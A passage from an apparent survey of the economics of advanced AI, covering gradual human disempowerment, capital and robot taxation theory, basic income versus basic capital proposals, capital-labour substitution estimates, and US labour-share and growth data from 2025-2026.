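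Critics of Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why people might keep their influence. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, replies that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The income from automation has to go somewhere, and governments can redistribute it. This reply is strong as long as officials obey elected governments, but it doesn't explain why they would keep obeying if they could defy voters with few consequences. That is the central worry in both Kulveit and colleagues' argument and Acemoglu and Robinson's theory.

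*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, accepts that institutions depend on human labour but argues that the proposed paths to disempowerment still require misaligned AI, which does not do what people want. If AI systems served their owners and users, people could have them manage investments and give political advice. But each system would serve whoever controlled it. The many people who own no shares would have no AI company working for them, so they would depend on their votes.

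Ownership is also a less secure source of income than work. A worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a wage, while someone who lives entirely on capital depends on the state to protect it. Owning an asset does not always bring control, either. Amazon and Google, for example, hold non-voting shares in Anthropic.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that the government give each citizen a unique key to some computing power, which only that person could use or lease to others. These owners could then withhold compute, as workers can withhold labour. If citizens held the keys to 80 percent of all compute, together they could stop most AI production. But they would have no leverage if the government could override the keys, so the proposal depends on technical or legal protection that the government cannot easily remove.

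People might also resist before they lost their influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out social movements, conflict and changes in public opinion that could slow or redirect AI. Jedlička expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause major disruption, possibly before the technology itself does. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, people would use the threat of revolt while they still had it. This makes a smooth loss of power less likely, but people could still lose the conflict.

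### A formula for human economic power

Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, tries to measure the loss of power with a formula. It defines human economic power as people's share of all labour income, including the income of AGI labour:

P = w_h × L_h / (w_h × L_h + w_a × L_a)

Here w_h and L_h are the wage and amount of human labour, and w_a and L_a are the same for AGI labour. The two amounts of labour add up to 1. Stiefenhofer then assumes that the human wage falls exponentially as AGI labour increases:

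w_h = w₀ × e^(−λL_a) and w_a = w_∞ × (1 − e^(−λL_a))

In this formula, λ sets how fast human power falls. With λ = 5 and both w₀ and w_∞ equal to 1, human power drops to 8 percent when AGI does half the work. The paper calls the transition mathematically inevitable, but the decline comes from the wage equation it assumes.

The paper's own production function leads to a different result, because human labour always earns a fixed fraction β₁ of output and AGI labour a fixed fraction β₂. P is therefore always β₁/(β₁ + β₂), however much AGI labour there is. If β₁ is 0.4 and β₂ is 0.2, human power stays at two thirds. The paper also states that the human wage falls to zero as firms employ fewer people, but in its wage equation the wage rises as the human workforce shrinks.

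Even if the assumed equations hold, human bargaining power may not decline early. Stiefenhofer writes that w_∞, the long-run wage of AGI labour, typically approaches zero. If w_∞ is 0.01 instead of 1, human power is still 90 percent when AGI does half the work, because AGI labour earns little at that wage.

A later paper, *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025), replaces this measure with the share of total income that goes to AGI labour and AGI capital. With the same type of production function, this share is also constant, so its minimum and maximum are equal. Stiefenhofer's rescaling of the share to run from 0 to 1 therefore divides zero by zero.

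A share of income would be an incomplete measure of power even if the mathematics worked. It leaves out votes, control of the army and income from stocks, and a well-paid population with no political rights would count as powerful.

### The missing link between wealth and politics

Very few formal models of advanced AI let political power and the distribution of wealth affect each other. Growiec and colleagues compare how different policies would change inequality at three stages of automation, but nobody in their framework chooses the policy. Maresca's model allocates AI labour by a fixed rule instead of a political process. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), a formal model of automation and welfare, lists the missing feedback from inequality to political instability among its limitations and suggests modelling how capital and labour bargain.

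Suppose the wealth of the richest tenth grows 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's before tax, and the government taxes only that group's wealth. If wealth buys influence, the tax rate might be 4 percent times the share of wealth that everyone else owns. When the richest tenth own 45 percent, the tax is 2.2 percent and their share falls. When they own 55 percent, the tax is only 1.8 percent and their share rises. Two countries with the same technology but slightly different starting distributions of wealth could therefore move towards opposite extremes.

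If voters instead respond to inequality by demanding more redistribution, the tax rate might be 4 percent times the share that the richest tenth own. That share would then move towards 50 percent in both countries. Scott Alexander expects voters to tax idle plutocrats, which resembles this case, while Kulveit and colleagues fear the other case. A model with a tax rate set in advance cannot be used to distinguish between the two.

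## Does the case for taxing capital change?

A government that wants to share the gains from AI has to decide what to tax. Economists have long advised governments not to tax capital in the long run, even to help workers. Whether that advice is right depends on how people save, and the question matters more as capital's share of income grows.

### Why the best long-run tax was zero

Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd separately concluded in the 1980s that governments should eventually stop taxing capital. *Optimal Taxation of Capital Income in General Equilibrium with Infinite Lives* (Chamley 1986) derives this result for people who live forever and may differ from one another. Judd's 1985 model has workers, who spend everything they receive, and owners, who do no work. In Judd's analysis, even a government that cares only about workers should eventually stop taxing the owners.

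The argument depends on applying the saving condition, r = ρ + σg, to the return after tax. Without growth, owners keep their wealth constant only if they earn exactly ρ after tax. If a tax pushes the return below ρ, they run down their capital until it is scarce enough to earn ρ after tax again. In the long run, a tax at rate τ therefore raises the return before tax to ρ/(1 − τ) and leaves the return after tax unchanged.

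Suppose output is 100, wages are 70, and the discount rate ρ and the depreciation rate are both 5 percent. Owners hold capital worth 300 and earn 15 after depreciation. A 20 percent tax on that income raises the pre-tax return from 5 to 6.25 percent. The capital stock shrinks to about 254, output to 95.1 and wages to 66.5. The tax raises 3.2, so even if workers receive all of it, they get 69.7, slightly less than before.

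*Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* (Straub and Werning, 2020) reduces Judd's proof to two conditions. Under the best plan, the return on capital before tax settles at the discount rate ρ, because society would gain from more investment if the return were higher. The owners' saving condition sets the return after tax at ρ as well. Both conditions can hold only if the tax is zero.

This argument holds only if the supply of capital is perfectly elastic. In *Uneven Growth*, savers hold more capital only at a higher return, so part of a tax would fall on them. However, *Taxing Capital Income* (Atkeson, Chari and Kehoe, 1999) relaxes Chamley's assumptions one at a time and finds that differences between households alone do not change the result that the long-run tax should be zero.

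### When people save for protection

Uninsured risk changes the case for taxing capital. *Optimal Capital Income Taxation with Incomplete Markets, Borrowing Constraints, and Constant Discounting* (Aiyagari, 1995) shows that the best long-run tax on capital income is positive if households cannot insure against a fall in pay and can borrow only a limited amount.

Such households value savings for protection as well as for the return. If they earned ρ after tax, they would keep accumulating without limit, so they settle at a finite amount of wealth only when the return is lower. The best plan still calls for a return of ρ before tax, and the tax makes up the difference:

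τ = 1 − (return after tax)/ρ

If ρ is 5 percent and households are willing to hold the right amount of capital at an after-tax return of 4 percent, the tax is 20 percent of the pre-tax return.

Automation strengthens this argument if it makes pay riskier. In Bayraktar's adverse scenario, precautionary saving pushes the return on capital far below the rate at which households discount the future. By Aiyagari's reasoning, households then hold far too much capital, because they give up consumption now for investments that add almost nothing later. One purpose of a capital tax in this scenario would be to shrink the capital stock.

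According to Wen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, economists have not settled whether a capital tax helps by reducing excess capital, by redistributing wealth or both. *Optimal Ramsey Capital Taxation with Endogenous Government Spending* (2016) finds that the long-run tax should differ from zero whenever the safe interest rate differs from the rate at which people discount the future. The two rates can differ even when households are identical, so uninsured risk is one of several possible reasons for a positive tax.

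### The zero-tax result fails in its own models

Straub and Werning keep Judd's assumptions and show that his conclusion often does not follow. His proof also assumes that the economy settles into a state where both classes consume and the capital stock is stable, but when σ is above 1, the best policy never leads to such a state.

The reason is how owners react to a tax they expect. Suppose an owner plans to spend half of 100 now and save half for later, then learns that the government will take 36 percent of whatever is saved. With σ = 2, the owner saves 55.6 instead of 50 to offset part of the loss. With σ = 1, saving stays at 50, and with σ = 0.5 it falls to 39. When σ is above 1, promising higher future taxes therefore increases the capital stock for a time, which raises wages. The best plan is for the government to keep promising higher rates, so the tax rises over time instead of falling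 to zero.

In the simulations, people discount the future by about 5 percent a year. If σ is 1, the tax settles at 5 percent of wealth a year, or about half the return. If σ is 1.25, it eventually approaches 85 percent of wealth. If σ is below 1, the tax falls to zero, but this can take centuries. Most of the examples in earlier sections use σ = 2, which is in the range where the tax rises.

The 85 percent figure is not a practical recommendation. It applies only after about two centuries, when the capital stock has fallen to the minimum needed to fund the government and workers consume almost nothing. Workers gain in the earlier years, to which the plan gives more weight. The policy also requires people to believe promises about taxes that governments will set generations later. But the result removes the theoretical presumption that a sensible capital tax must eventually fall to zero.

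Chamley's model caps the tax on capital, and Straub and Werning prove that the optimal tax can stay at that cap forever if σ is above 1 and government debt is high enough. Sanchirico's *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High* (2020) concludes that Judd's result of a zero tax depends on an implicit assumption about how saving responds to taxes, and that the opposite assumption is equally plausible.

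### Taxing robots while workers are stuck

A robot tax, unlike a general capital tax, targets the machines that compete with particular workers. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, study it in a model where people choose their skills when young. Falling automation costs reduce the pay of routine workers, and a robot tax supports the wages of those already in the labour force, who can no longer move to non-routine jobs.

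Guerreiro and colleagues find that the government should tax robots while routine workers who can no longer change occupation are still working, and set the tax to zero once they retire. Young people can prepare for other occupations, so they don't need the tax's protection. If the youngest of the workers who cannot switch are 25 and retire at 65, the tax lasts at most 40 years. The argument for ending it would be weaker if AI eventually took over non-routine jobs too, because young people would then have no other occupations to prepare for. Beraja and Zorzi also recommend a temporary tax, but their reason is that displaced workers cannot borrow.

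Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, estimate how high a robot tax should be from evidence on how robots changed wages at different levels of pay. Given existing American income taxes, they put it at between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value. The tax is small because income taxes already do much of the redistribution, and a robot tax helps only by changing wages before tax. Doubling the tax would also double its benefit but roughly quadruple its cost.

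They also show that the best robot tax can fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises. The right rate depends on how much one more robot would widen the wage gap, not on how wide the gap already is.

### When labour taxes stop raising enough

Most tax systems rely on wages. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a 2026 working paper, calculate the most that a labour tax can raise as a share of output:

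(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. With ε = 0.5, labour taxes can raise at most 46 percent of output when the capital share is 40 percent, and 5 percent when it is 95 percent. American taxes now raise about 25 percent of output. Labour taxes alone could not raise that much if the capital share exceeded 71 percent, and at 71 percent the rate would have to be 87.5 percent.

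Korinek and Lockwood recommend consumption taxes as the main replacement while people still consume most of what the economy produces. If a tax adds 25 percent to all prices, someone with $100 can buy goods worth $80 before tax today, or save the money at 5 percent interest and buy goods worth $84 next year. The return to saving is still 5 percent, whereas a 50 percent tax on capital income would cut it to 2.5 percent. But the consumption tax also takes a fifth of the purchasing power of existing wealth, so it acts like a one-off wealth tax.

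If nobody earned wages, a very high consumption tax with equal payments to everyone could make consumption almost equal without discouraging saving. In practice, people would evade the tax or produce more for themselves at home. Korinek and Lockwood find that if the consumption tax cannot be set high enough, the government should tax capital income as well.

Taxes on economic rents are better still, because they do not discourage investment, but rents are hard to tell from ordinary returns. If the government must tax an AI company's rent and its ordinary profit at the same rate, Korinek and Lockwood's model gives a higher rate than it would for ordinary profit alone. *Should capital income be taxed in the steady state?* makes the more general point that the optimal long-run capital tax differs from zero when the government cannot tax every input at its optimal rate.

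Consumption taxes also fail if AI systems, or owners who already have all they want, reinvest nearly everything. Korinek and Lockwood then compare taxing the AI's capital to harvesting, since taking more each year gives people more now but leaves less to grow. In their simplest case, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent of the capital a year. Capital that would otherwise grow by 20 percent a year then still grows by 15 percent. With σ = 2 instead of 1, the best rate rises to about 11 percent and growth falls to 7 percent.

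In this calculation, the tax does not change how much the AI spends on its own goals. If owners save less in response, the tax slows growth. Suppose machines do all the work and earn a 22 percent return, with ρ = 2 percent and σ = 2. Growth is then 8.9 percent a year with a 10 percent tax on that return, and 7.8 percent with a 20 percent tax. The higher tax raises twice as much at first, but after about 63 years the lower one raises more a year. Unlike in Judd's model, the tax cannot lower wages by making capital scarce, because the wage already equals the rent on a machine.

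In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) considers these reforms less radical than they sound, since most rich countries already tax both consumption and capital. He argues that taxing owners helps people accept the economic system as legitimate, a benefit that standard models omit. He doubts that a basic income would help displaced workers enough, and suggests subsidizing work that people find meaningful. He also sees little reason to expect AI systems to pay tax if they were truly beyond human control.

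### Paying people an income or giving them capital

Governments must also decide how to hand out the money. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals by how much control people get over the capital that produces their income.

| Proposal | What people receive | What control they have |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from owners | None |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the state | Their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
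| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares the state owns | Votes, plus the state's rights as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Dividends and, if the shares carry votes, a say in the company |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Equipment they can shut down | The power to stop production, as in a strike |

They also mention universal basic services, such as free housing and food, which differ in what people receive instead of who controls the capital.

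A basic income funded by a tax on capital can at first pay people the same amount as universal basic capital, which gives them a stake in companies. If capital earns 80, a 25 percent tax and a 25 percent stake in every company each bring in 20. But parliament can end a basic income by changing a budget, while it would have to take people's property to end universal basic capital. Shareholders also keep their dividends if a company moves abroad.

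Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might provide capital directly rather than cash, which people could use to buy shares themselves. Some people would save too little or invest badly. Widespread ownership could protect everyone from a few people with too much power. The state could also invest at lower cost, or in private companies that are closed to small savers. In favour of cash, they note that rich countries already support many people whose labour earns little, especially the elderly, so a basic income might last.

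In their September 2026 survey, Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital partly because its payments grow with the capital stock. They add that people must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again.

Even if citizens were banned from selling their shares, their portion of all capital might still shrink. Suppose citizens own 20 percent of all companies, which earn 10 percent a year, reinvest half and pay out the rest. Citizens spend their dividends, while the other owners invest theirs in new companies. Citizens' wealth then grows by 5 percent a year and the others' by 10 percent. After 50 years, the citizens' share of all capital has fallen from 20 to about 2 percent. An annual tax on all capital income would cover the new companies, as would a rule that gave citizens part of every new one.

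Trammell and Ho set aside how the state raises its revenue, and here the survey by Growiec and colleagues adds several proposals:

- **Permits for compute and robots.** The state caps total production, auctions the permits and pays the proceeds to citizens. This resembles a capital tax with a basic income, but companies pay before they build, which makes evasion harder.
- **Taxes on land and energy.** Land cannot move abroad, and governments can already measure electricity use. Natural resources earn only a small share of income, however, so these taxes may raise little until that share grows.
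- **Company contributions to a citizens' fund.** Large companies hand over part of their shares. Basing the contribution on sales within the country gives them less reason to move.
- **Token taxes on the use of AI models.** In the survey's framework, these help only for a while, because AI software's share of income eventually shrinks.

Korinek and Lockwood would charge a token tax to consumers and exempt businesses, so it would tax consumption and not production. The survey instead treats a token tax as a tax on the income of AI software. Because the survey does not model saving decisions, it can show which incomes a tax falls on but not how much capital or output the economy would lose.

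### Why the same tax ranks high in one model and low in another

The table shows the effects of a 20 percent tax on capital income in two economies: the one from Judd's argument, and one where automation has doubled the capital share. Workers receive the revenue. Owners' incomes are after tax and depreciation. Output before the tax is 100 in both.

| How capital responds | Workers, capital share 30% | Owners, capital share 30% | Workers, capital share 60% | Owners, capital share 60% |
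|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 70 | 15 | 40 | 30 |
| Capital stays the same | 73 | 12 | 46 | 24 |
| Owners save less until they earn 5% again | 69.7 | 12.7 | 39.1 | 22.3 |
| Owners move capital abroad, where it earns 5% | 69.7 | 15 | 39.1 | 30 |

A higher capital share doubles workers' gain from a capital tax before capital adjusts, from 3 to 6, but triples their eventual loss, from 0.3 to 0.9. Automation therefore makes the response of capital more important, but it doesn't settle whether capital should be taxed. This helps explain why Wossnig's wealth tax, which leaves the machines in use, looks so much better than the IMF's tax on capital, which shrinks the capital stock.

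If capital owners can leave the country, workers bear the whole cost of a tax on capital. NBER's *Capital Income Taxes* describes this as the usual outcome in a small open economy. Countries could avoid it by coordinating their taxes, or by taxing things that cannot leave, such as land and sales to local customers. A public stake in companies also keeps paying after they move. The advantages of these options matter much less in a closed economy.

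Rankings also depend on the goal. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models workers AI can replace, workers who build AI, and others, such as doctors, whose pay grows with output. In the model, the government taxes the builders to support the replaceable workers. The figures below are invented but follow the model's pattern.

| | Before AI | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
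| Output | 100 | 105 | 150 |
| Total pay of replaceable workers | 30 | 27 | 24 |
| Total pay of AI builders | 10 | 15 | 36 |
| Tax on builders that keeps replaceable workers at 30 | 0% | 20% | 17% |
| Tax on builders that gives everyone the same percentage gain | 0% | 30% | 58% |

A government that wants only to prevent losses can eventually lower the tax, while one that wants to share the gains equally must keep raising it. Jackson and Kanik find that if a monopoly sells the AI, taxing its profits raises too little at first to compensate the replaceable workers, but can raise enough later.

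Consumption taxes do well in Korinek and Lockwood's model because they don't reduce the return on saving and they make consumption more equal. Trammell and Patel's reason for taxing capital is to spread power. Consumption taxes do much less to achieve this, because someone who reinvests everything pays no tax until they spend.

A shortage of demand can reverse the ranking again. When people already save more than firms want to invest, the case for a tax that protects saving is weaker and the case for an automation tax is strongest. Bond and Kremens study a choice between redistribution and slower automation, where the ranking depends instead on how much income people gain for each point of growth lost.

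## What do the data say about the assumptions that decide the answers?

Whether a capital tax helps workers, whether wealth keeps concentrating and whether AI causes a slump depend on a few quantities that economists can try to measure. Most estimates describe the economy before advanced AI, which may change some of these quantities.

### How easily machines have replaced workers

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is hard to measure because wages and technology change together. If firms buy more machines while wages are rising, they may be responding to the wages, or the machines may have improved. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, avoid this problem by comparing American factories in areas with different wages. They isolate wage differences that come from the supply of workers, such as those that arise because many people want to live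 in places with a pleasant climate. Where wages are 10 percent higher, factories use roughly 3 to 5 percent more capital relative to labour.

The elasticity for manufacturing as a whole is higher, because a rise in wages also gives highly automated factories a cost advantage, and they take customers from the others. In the simplest version of the model, it equals

(1 − χ) × e + χ × d

Here e is the elasticity within factories and d measures how strongly customers respond to prices. The index χ is 0 if all factories are equally automated and 1 if each uses only machines or only people. With e = 0.4, d = 3 and χ = 0.07, the result is 0.58. Oberfield and Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing, with a slight decline since 1970.

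Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) review 2,419 estimates in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, which Trammell and Patel cite, and put the long-run elasticity for the whole American economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collect 3,186 estimates in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*. Their average is 0.9, but it falls to 0.3 after correcting for publication bias and two problems of method. A few well-known estimates are above 1, including Piketty's 1.3 to 1.6.

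With an elasticity of substitution between 0.45 and 0.87, capital and labour are gross complements. Doubling the capital stock with the same workforce would then lower capital's share of income from 30 percent to between 16 and 28 percent.

In American manufacturing, the labour share fell by more than 15 percentage points over several decades. Oberfield and Raval calculate that technology favouring capital lowered it by 20 points between 1970 and 2010, while the rising cost of labour relative to capital offset part of the fall. Faster accumulation of capital cannot explain the decline. This supports the task-based models, in which automation lowers the labour share even though capital and labour are complements.

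Estimates of the elasticity between tasks vary too much to settle how fast AI could make the economy grow. In Jones and Tonetti's formula for weak links, infinitely productive cognitive labour raises output by 39 percent if the elasticity is 0.45, and about fifteenfold if it is 0.87. In the simple version of Bond and Kremens's model, the fastest automation that keeps the labour share stable is 5.5 percent a year if the elasticity is 0.45, and 1.3 percent if it is 0.87.

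Both formulas use the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which economists cannot observe directly. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Software Eating the World?* that this elasticity equals the one between capital and labour if each task is done entirely by people or entirely by machines. Otherwise, estimates of the capital-labour elasticity mix substitution between tasks with substitution within them.

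### Why AI may be different

Bontadini and colleagues use data from nine industries in 12 countries between 1998 and 2019. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.54 between capital and labour, and 0.39 between software and all other inputs. In their simulation, the price of software and computing equipment falls by 10 percent a year. Firms buy more of both, but not enough to offset the lower prices, so the labour share rises.

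They warn that the elasticities could rise above 1, reversing this result, if AI learns to do the work of combining tasks, such as coordination and judgement. Their data end before the current generation of AI and exclude the software industry. *AI and jobs* (2025) also doubts that such estimates apply to AI, because total capital includes so many kinds of equipment that its elasticity is a poor guide to that of any one kind.

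The elasticity for AI could also change as the technology spreads. *AI and Scale* (2026) models firms that pay a fixed cost to train an AI system and a smaller cost each time they use it, so automation is cheaper for large firms. Calibrated to computer vision, the model predicts that firms with 60 percent of employment will automate by 2035. In the model, the elasticity between AI and labour starts above 1 and later drops below it, so cheaper AI first lowers the labour share and then raises it. An estimate from the early years of adoption could therefore give the wrong sign for AI's effect on the labour share in later years.

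Direct estimates for AI research are even less certain. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI companies can replace researchers with compute, using 27 yearly observations. One specification gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Another, which accounts for the growing size of the models companies train, gives −0.10, which is effectively no substitution.

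AI need not lower wages even if its elasticity of substitution with labour is well above 1. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI lowers wages only if this elasticity exceeds 1/α, where α is the share of income going to other capital. If α is one third, the threshold is 3. At elasticities between 1 and 3, workers receive a smaller share of output but still earn more.

### Returns, spending and share ownership

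Differences in returns account for most of the variation in wealth inequality across Wossnig's wealth-tax simulations. The best-known evidence on these differences is a 2020 study of Norwegian tax records. Andreas Fagereng and colleagues found that some people persistently earn higher returns than others, even on the same type of asset, and that returns tend to rise with wealth.

Persistent differences in returns are hard to separate from luck. If everyone had the same expected return, but each person's yearly return varied randomly with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, average returns over 12 years would still have a standard deviation of 4.3 points across people. That is close to the 5 points that Wossnig assumes. To tell skill or other lasting advantages from luck, researchers need to check whether the same people do well again in later years.

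Past returns also reflect differences in investment skill, risk-taking and access to private companies, so they cannot show how large the gap would be if AI gave everyone equally good advice.

Bayraktar uses Federal Reserve figures in which the top fifth of households by income spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, and everyone else spends 7.5 cents. These figures are hard to apply to the slump models, which use spending out of income rather than wealth. If wealth earns 5 percent a year, an extra dollar produces 5 cents of income, and spending 0.8 cents of that corresponds to an MPC of 0.16. This is close to the 0.15 and 0.2 that Chen and Imas assume for owners, but well below the 0.30 to 0.40 in the studies Chen cites.

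The size of a slump depends partly on the owners' marginal propensity to consume (MPC). Suppose 3 percent of output moves from workers who spend 90 percent of their income to owners. Consumption initially falls by 2.2 percent of output if the owners' MPC is 0.16, and by 1.5 percent if it is 0.40. AI could also change MPCs, since workers who fear for their jobs may save more.

Federal Reserve figures for the third quarter of 2025, also in Bayraktar, show that the richest 1 percent of American households held 50.2 percent of company shares and mutual funds. The next 9 percent held 37.2 percent, and the poorer half held 1.1 percent. These figures cover all companies, so they do not show who owns the AI developers.

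Bayraktar's diagnostic for the American economy combines the ownership figures, which rank households by wealth, with the spending figures, which rank them by income. A retired couple with valuable shares and a modest pension could therefore be in the top group for ownership and the lower group for spending.

| Quantity | Estimate | Source | Conclusion that depends on it | How AI could change it |
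|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour, US economy | 0.45 to 0.87 | Knoblach and colleagues | Accumulating capital alone lowers the capital share | Could raise it above 1 |
| The same elasticity, US manufacturing | 0.5 to 0.7 | Oberfield and Raval | Technology, not accumulation, lowered manufacturing's labour share | Could raise it above 1 |
| Standard deviation of persistent returns | 5 percentage points | Wossnig | Wealth concentrates even if all households follow the same saving rule | Better advice could narrow the gap |
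| Spending per extra dollar of wealth | 0.8 cents in the top fifth by income, 7.5 cents for others | Bayraktar | Moving income to owners weakens demand | Riskier pay could increase saving |
| Share of US equities held by the richest tenth | 87.4% | Bayraktar | Most extra profits go to a small group | Higher prices for AI shares could raise or lower it, depending on who owns them |

### The American economy in 2025 and 2026

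Workers in US nonfarm businesses received 53.0 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The share was 53.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025, also a record low when it was reported, and 53.7 percent in the following quarter.

Part of this decline may come from revisions to the data. BLS revised its estimates of output and pay back to 2021 before publishing the latest figure, so the three numbers are not fully comparable. Bayraktar quotes 54.1 percent for the first quarter of 2026 from another release, and the gap between the two releases is half as large as the whole decline. In the modest scenario from Korinek and colleagues, AI lowers the labour share by only 0.6 points by 2030, so revisions of this size could easily hide such an effect or create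 the appearance of one.

Output per hour has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, the same as its average since 1947. It rose by 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025, and was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Real hourly pay rose by 1.0 percent over the past year. If firms' prices rose as fast as consumer prices, the slower growth of pay would have lowered the labour share by about 0.6 percentage points.

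Real pay can thus rise while the labour share falls. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that this is the usual pattern. For example, suppose capital per worker is 10 and output per worker is 10^α, where α is the capital share. The wage is 1.51 when the labour share is 60 percent, 1.60 when it is 43 percent and 1.26 when it is 20 percent. Automation, which lowers the labour share, therefore raises wages up to a point and then lowers them. Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is still above the wage-maximizing level in all 12 countries they study, and that the decline in the labour share accounted for 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

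Their argument assumes competitive markets. If the labour share falls because firms raise their markups, workers lose without any gain in productivity. The national figure cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Economic growth has been much less steady than productivity. The economy grew at an annual rate of 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and 4.3 percent in the third (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The government had first estimated 3.4 percent for the third quarter, and Brown attributes the revision to consumer spending and investment in AI and software.

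*US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate, business investment grew at a rate of 12.7 percent and investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4 percent. Housing investment fell 3.3 percent because of high mortgage rates. Consumer spending also contributed to growth, rising 3.8 percent.

### Do firms that use AI pay less of their income to workers?

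A firm's labour share is its pay per worker divided by its output per worker, where output is net of the cost of materials. Many studies of AI measure employment, pay or productivity separately, which makes it hard to tell how the share changes.

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI raises labour productivity at European firms by 4 percent, with no loss of jobs. The gain comes from more capital per worker, and firms that adopt AI also pay higher wages. But if AI raises pay by less than 4 percent, the labour share falls. For example, a pay rise of 2 percent would lower a firm's labour share from 60 percent to 58.8 percent.

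American firms that used AI employed 32 percent of workers in the winter of 2025 to 2026, according to the Census Bureau survey cited by Bayraktar. If these firms also produce about 32 percent of output, a 1.2-point fall in the labour share at each of them would lower the national share by about 0.4 points.

American evidence on how AI affects jobs is mixed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66 percent of firms that use AI use it to help workers with tasks, and only 2 percent report cutting jobs. But employment tends to fall where firms build AI into more of their business functions and invest in it. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) finds little sign of job losses across the economy in the near term, though executives at larger companies expect cuts. Early figures may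 therefore understate the effect of deeper adoption.

Pay per worker does not seem to have fallen in finance. *From Clerks to Agentic-AI* (2026) finds no detectable link between automation and labour costs per employee at financial firms. The estimated effect is positive but only half its standard error. The labour share could still have fallen if output per employee rose faster than pay.

Data on freelancers show replacement more clearly. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) tracks thousands of companies' spending on online freelance marketplaces and AI providers. The firms most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of freelance work with about 3 cents of AI spending. If the AI does equally good work, they saved 97 percent, compared with the 30 percent that Moll and colleagues assume for routine automation. Savings this large make the average wage more likely to rise, even though the freelancers are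 worse off. But online marketplaces specialize in tasks that are easy to automate, so the figure probably overstates savings elsewhere.

Different measures of AI use can also give different answers. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, notes that some datasets record companies that invent AI, some record companies that use it, and some capture only what investors believe. A company that sells AI may hire quickly while its customers cut jobs.

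### A boom that could still end in a slump

So far, the American economy looks more like Fornaro and Wolf's boom than their slump. Demand from households and businesses grew at a 5.8 percent rate in the third quarter, according to Brown, and consumer prices in October were 3.8 percent higher than a year earlier. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, automation under full employment also begins with strong investment and rising prices.

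The falling labour share does not help distinguish the two outcomes. In the model it drops from 60 to 57 percent in both, because it depends on which tasks machines do. Anthropic's scenarios, in which households do not differ in saving or wealth, also combine a lower labour share with faster growth, so this combination does not show whether differences between households affect total output.

Inflation is also ambiguous evidence, because fighting with Iran has raised energy prices. One quarter of fast growth is limited evidence too, and nonfarm business output was only 2.3 percent higher than a year earlier, according to BLS figures that predate the latest revision.

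Investment in data centres raises output as soon as construction starts, whether or not the AI later proves useful. Data up to 2024 show limited use of AI outside the technology industry. Bontadini and colleagues find that the share of income going to digital capital rose mostly in industries that produce software, and only modestly elsewhere. Counting payments for cloud services makes the increase elsewhere larger, but those payments cover ordinary computing as well as AI.

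The slump models are distinctive in predicting that, after the investment boom, owners' saving will hold down demand unless interest rates fall. In October 2026, real consumer spending stalled and the saving rate rose from 3.6 to 4.1 percent, but one month of data is weak evidence of a lasting change. If investment slows, a rising saving rate and growing unemployment despite interest rates near zero would support the slump models, while steady employment with only slightly lower interest rates would support the boom models.
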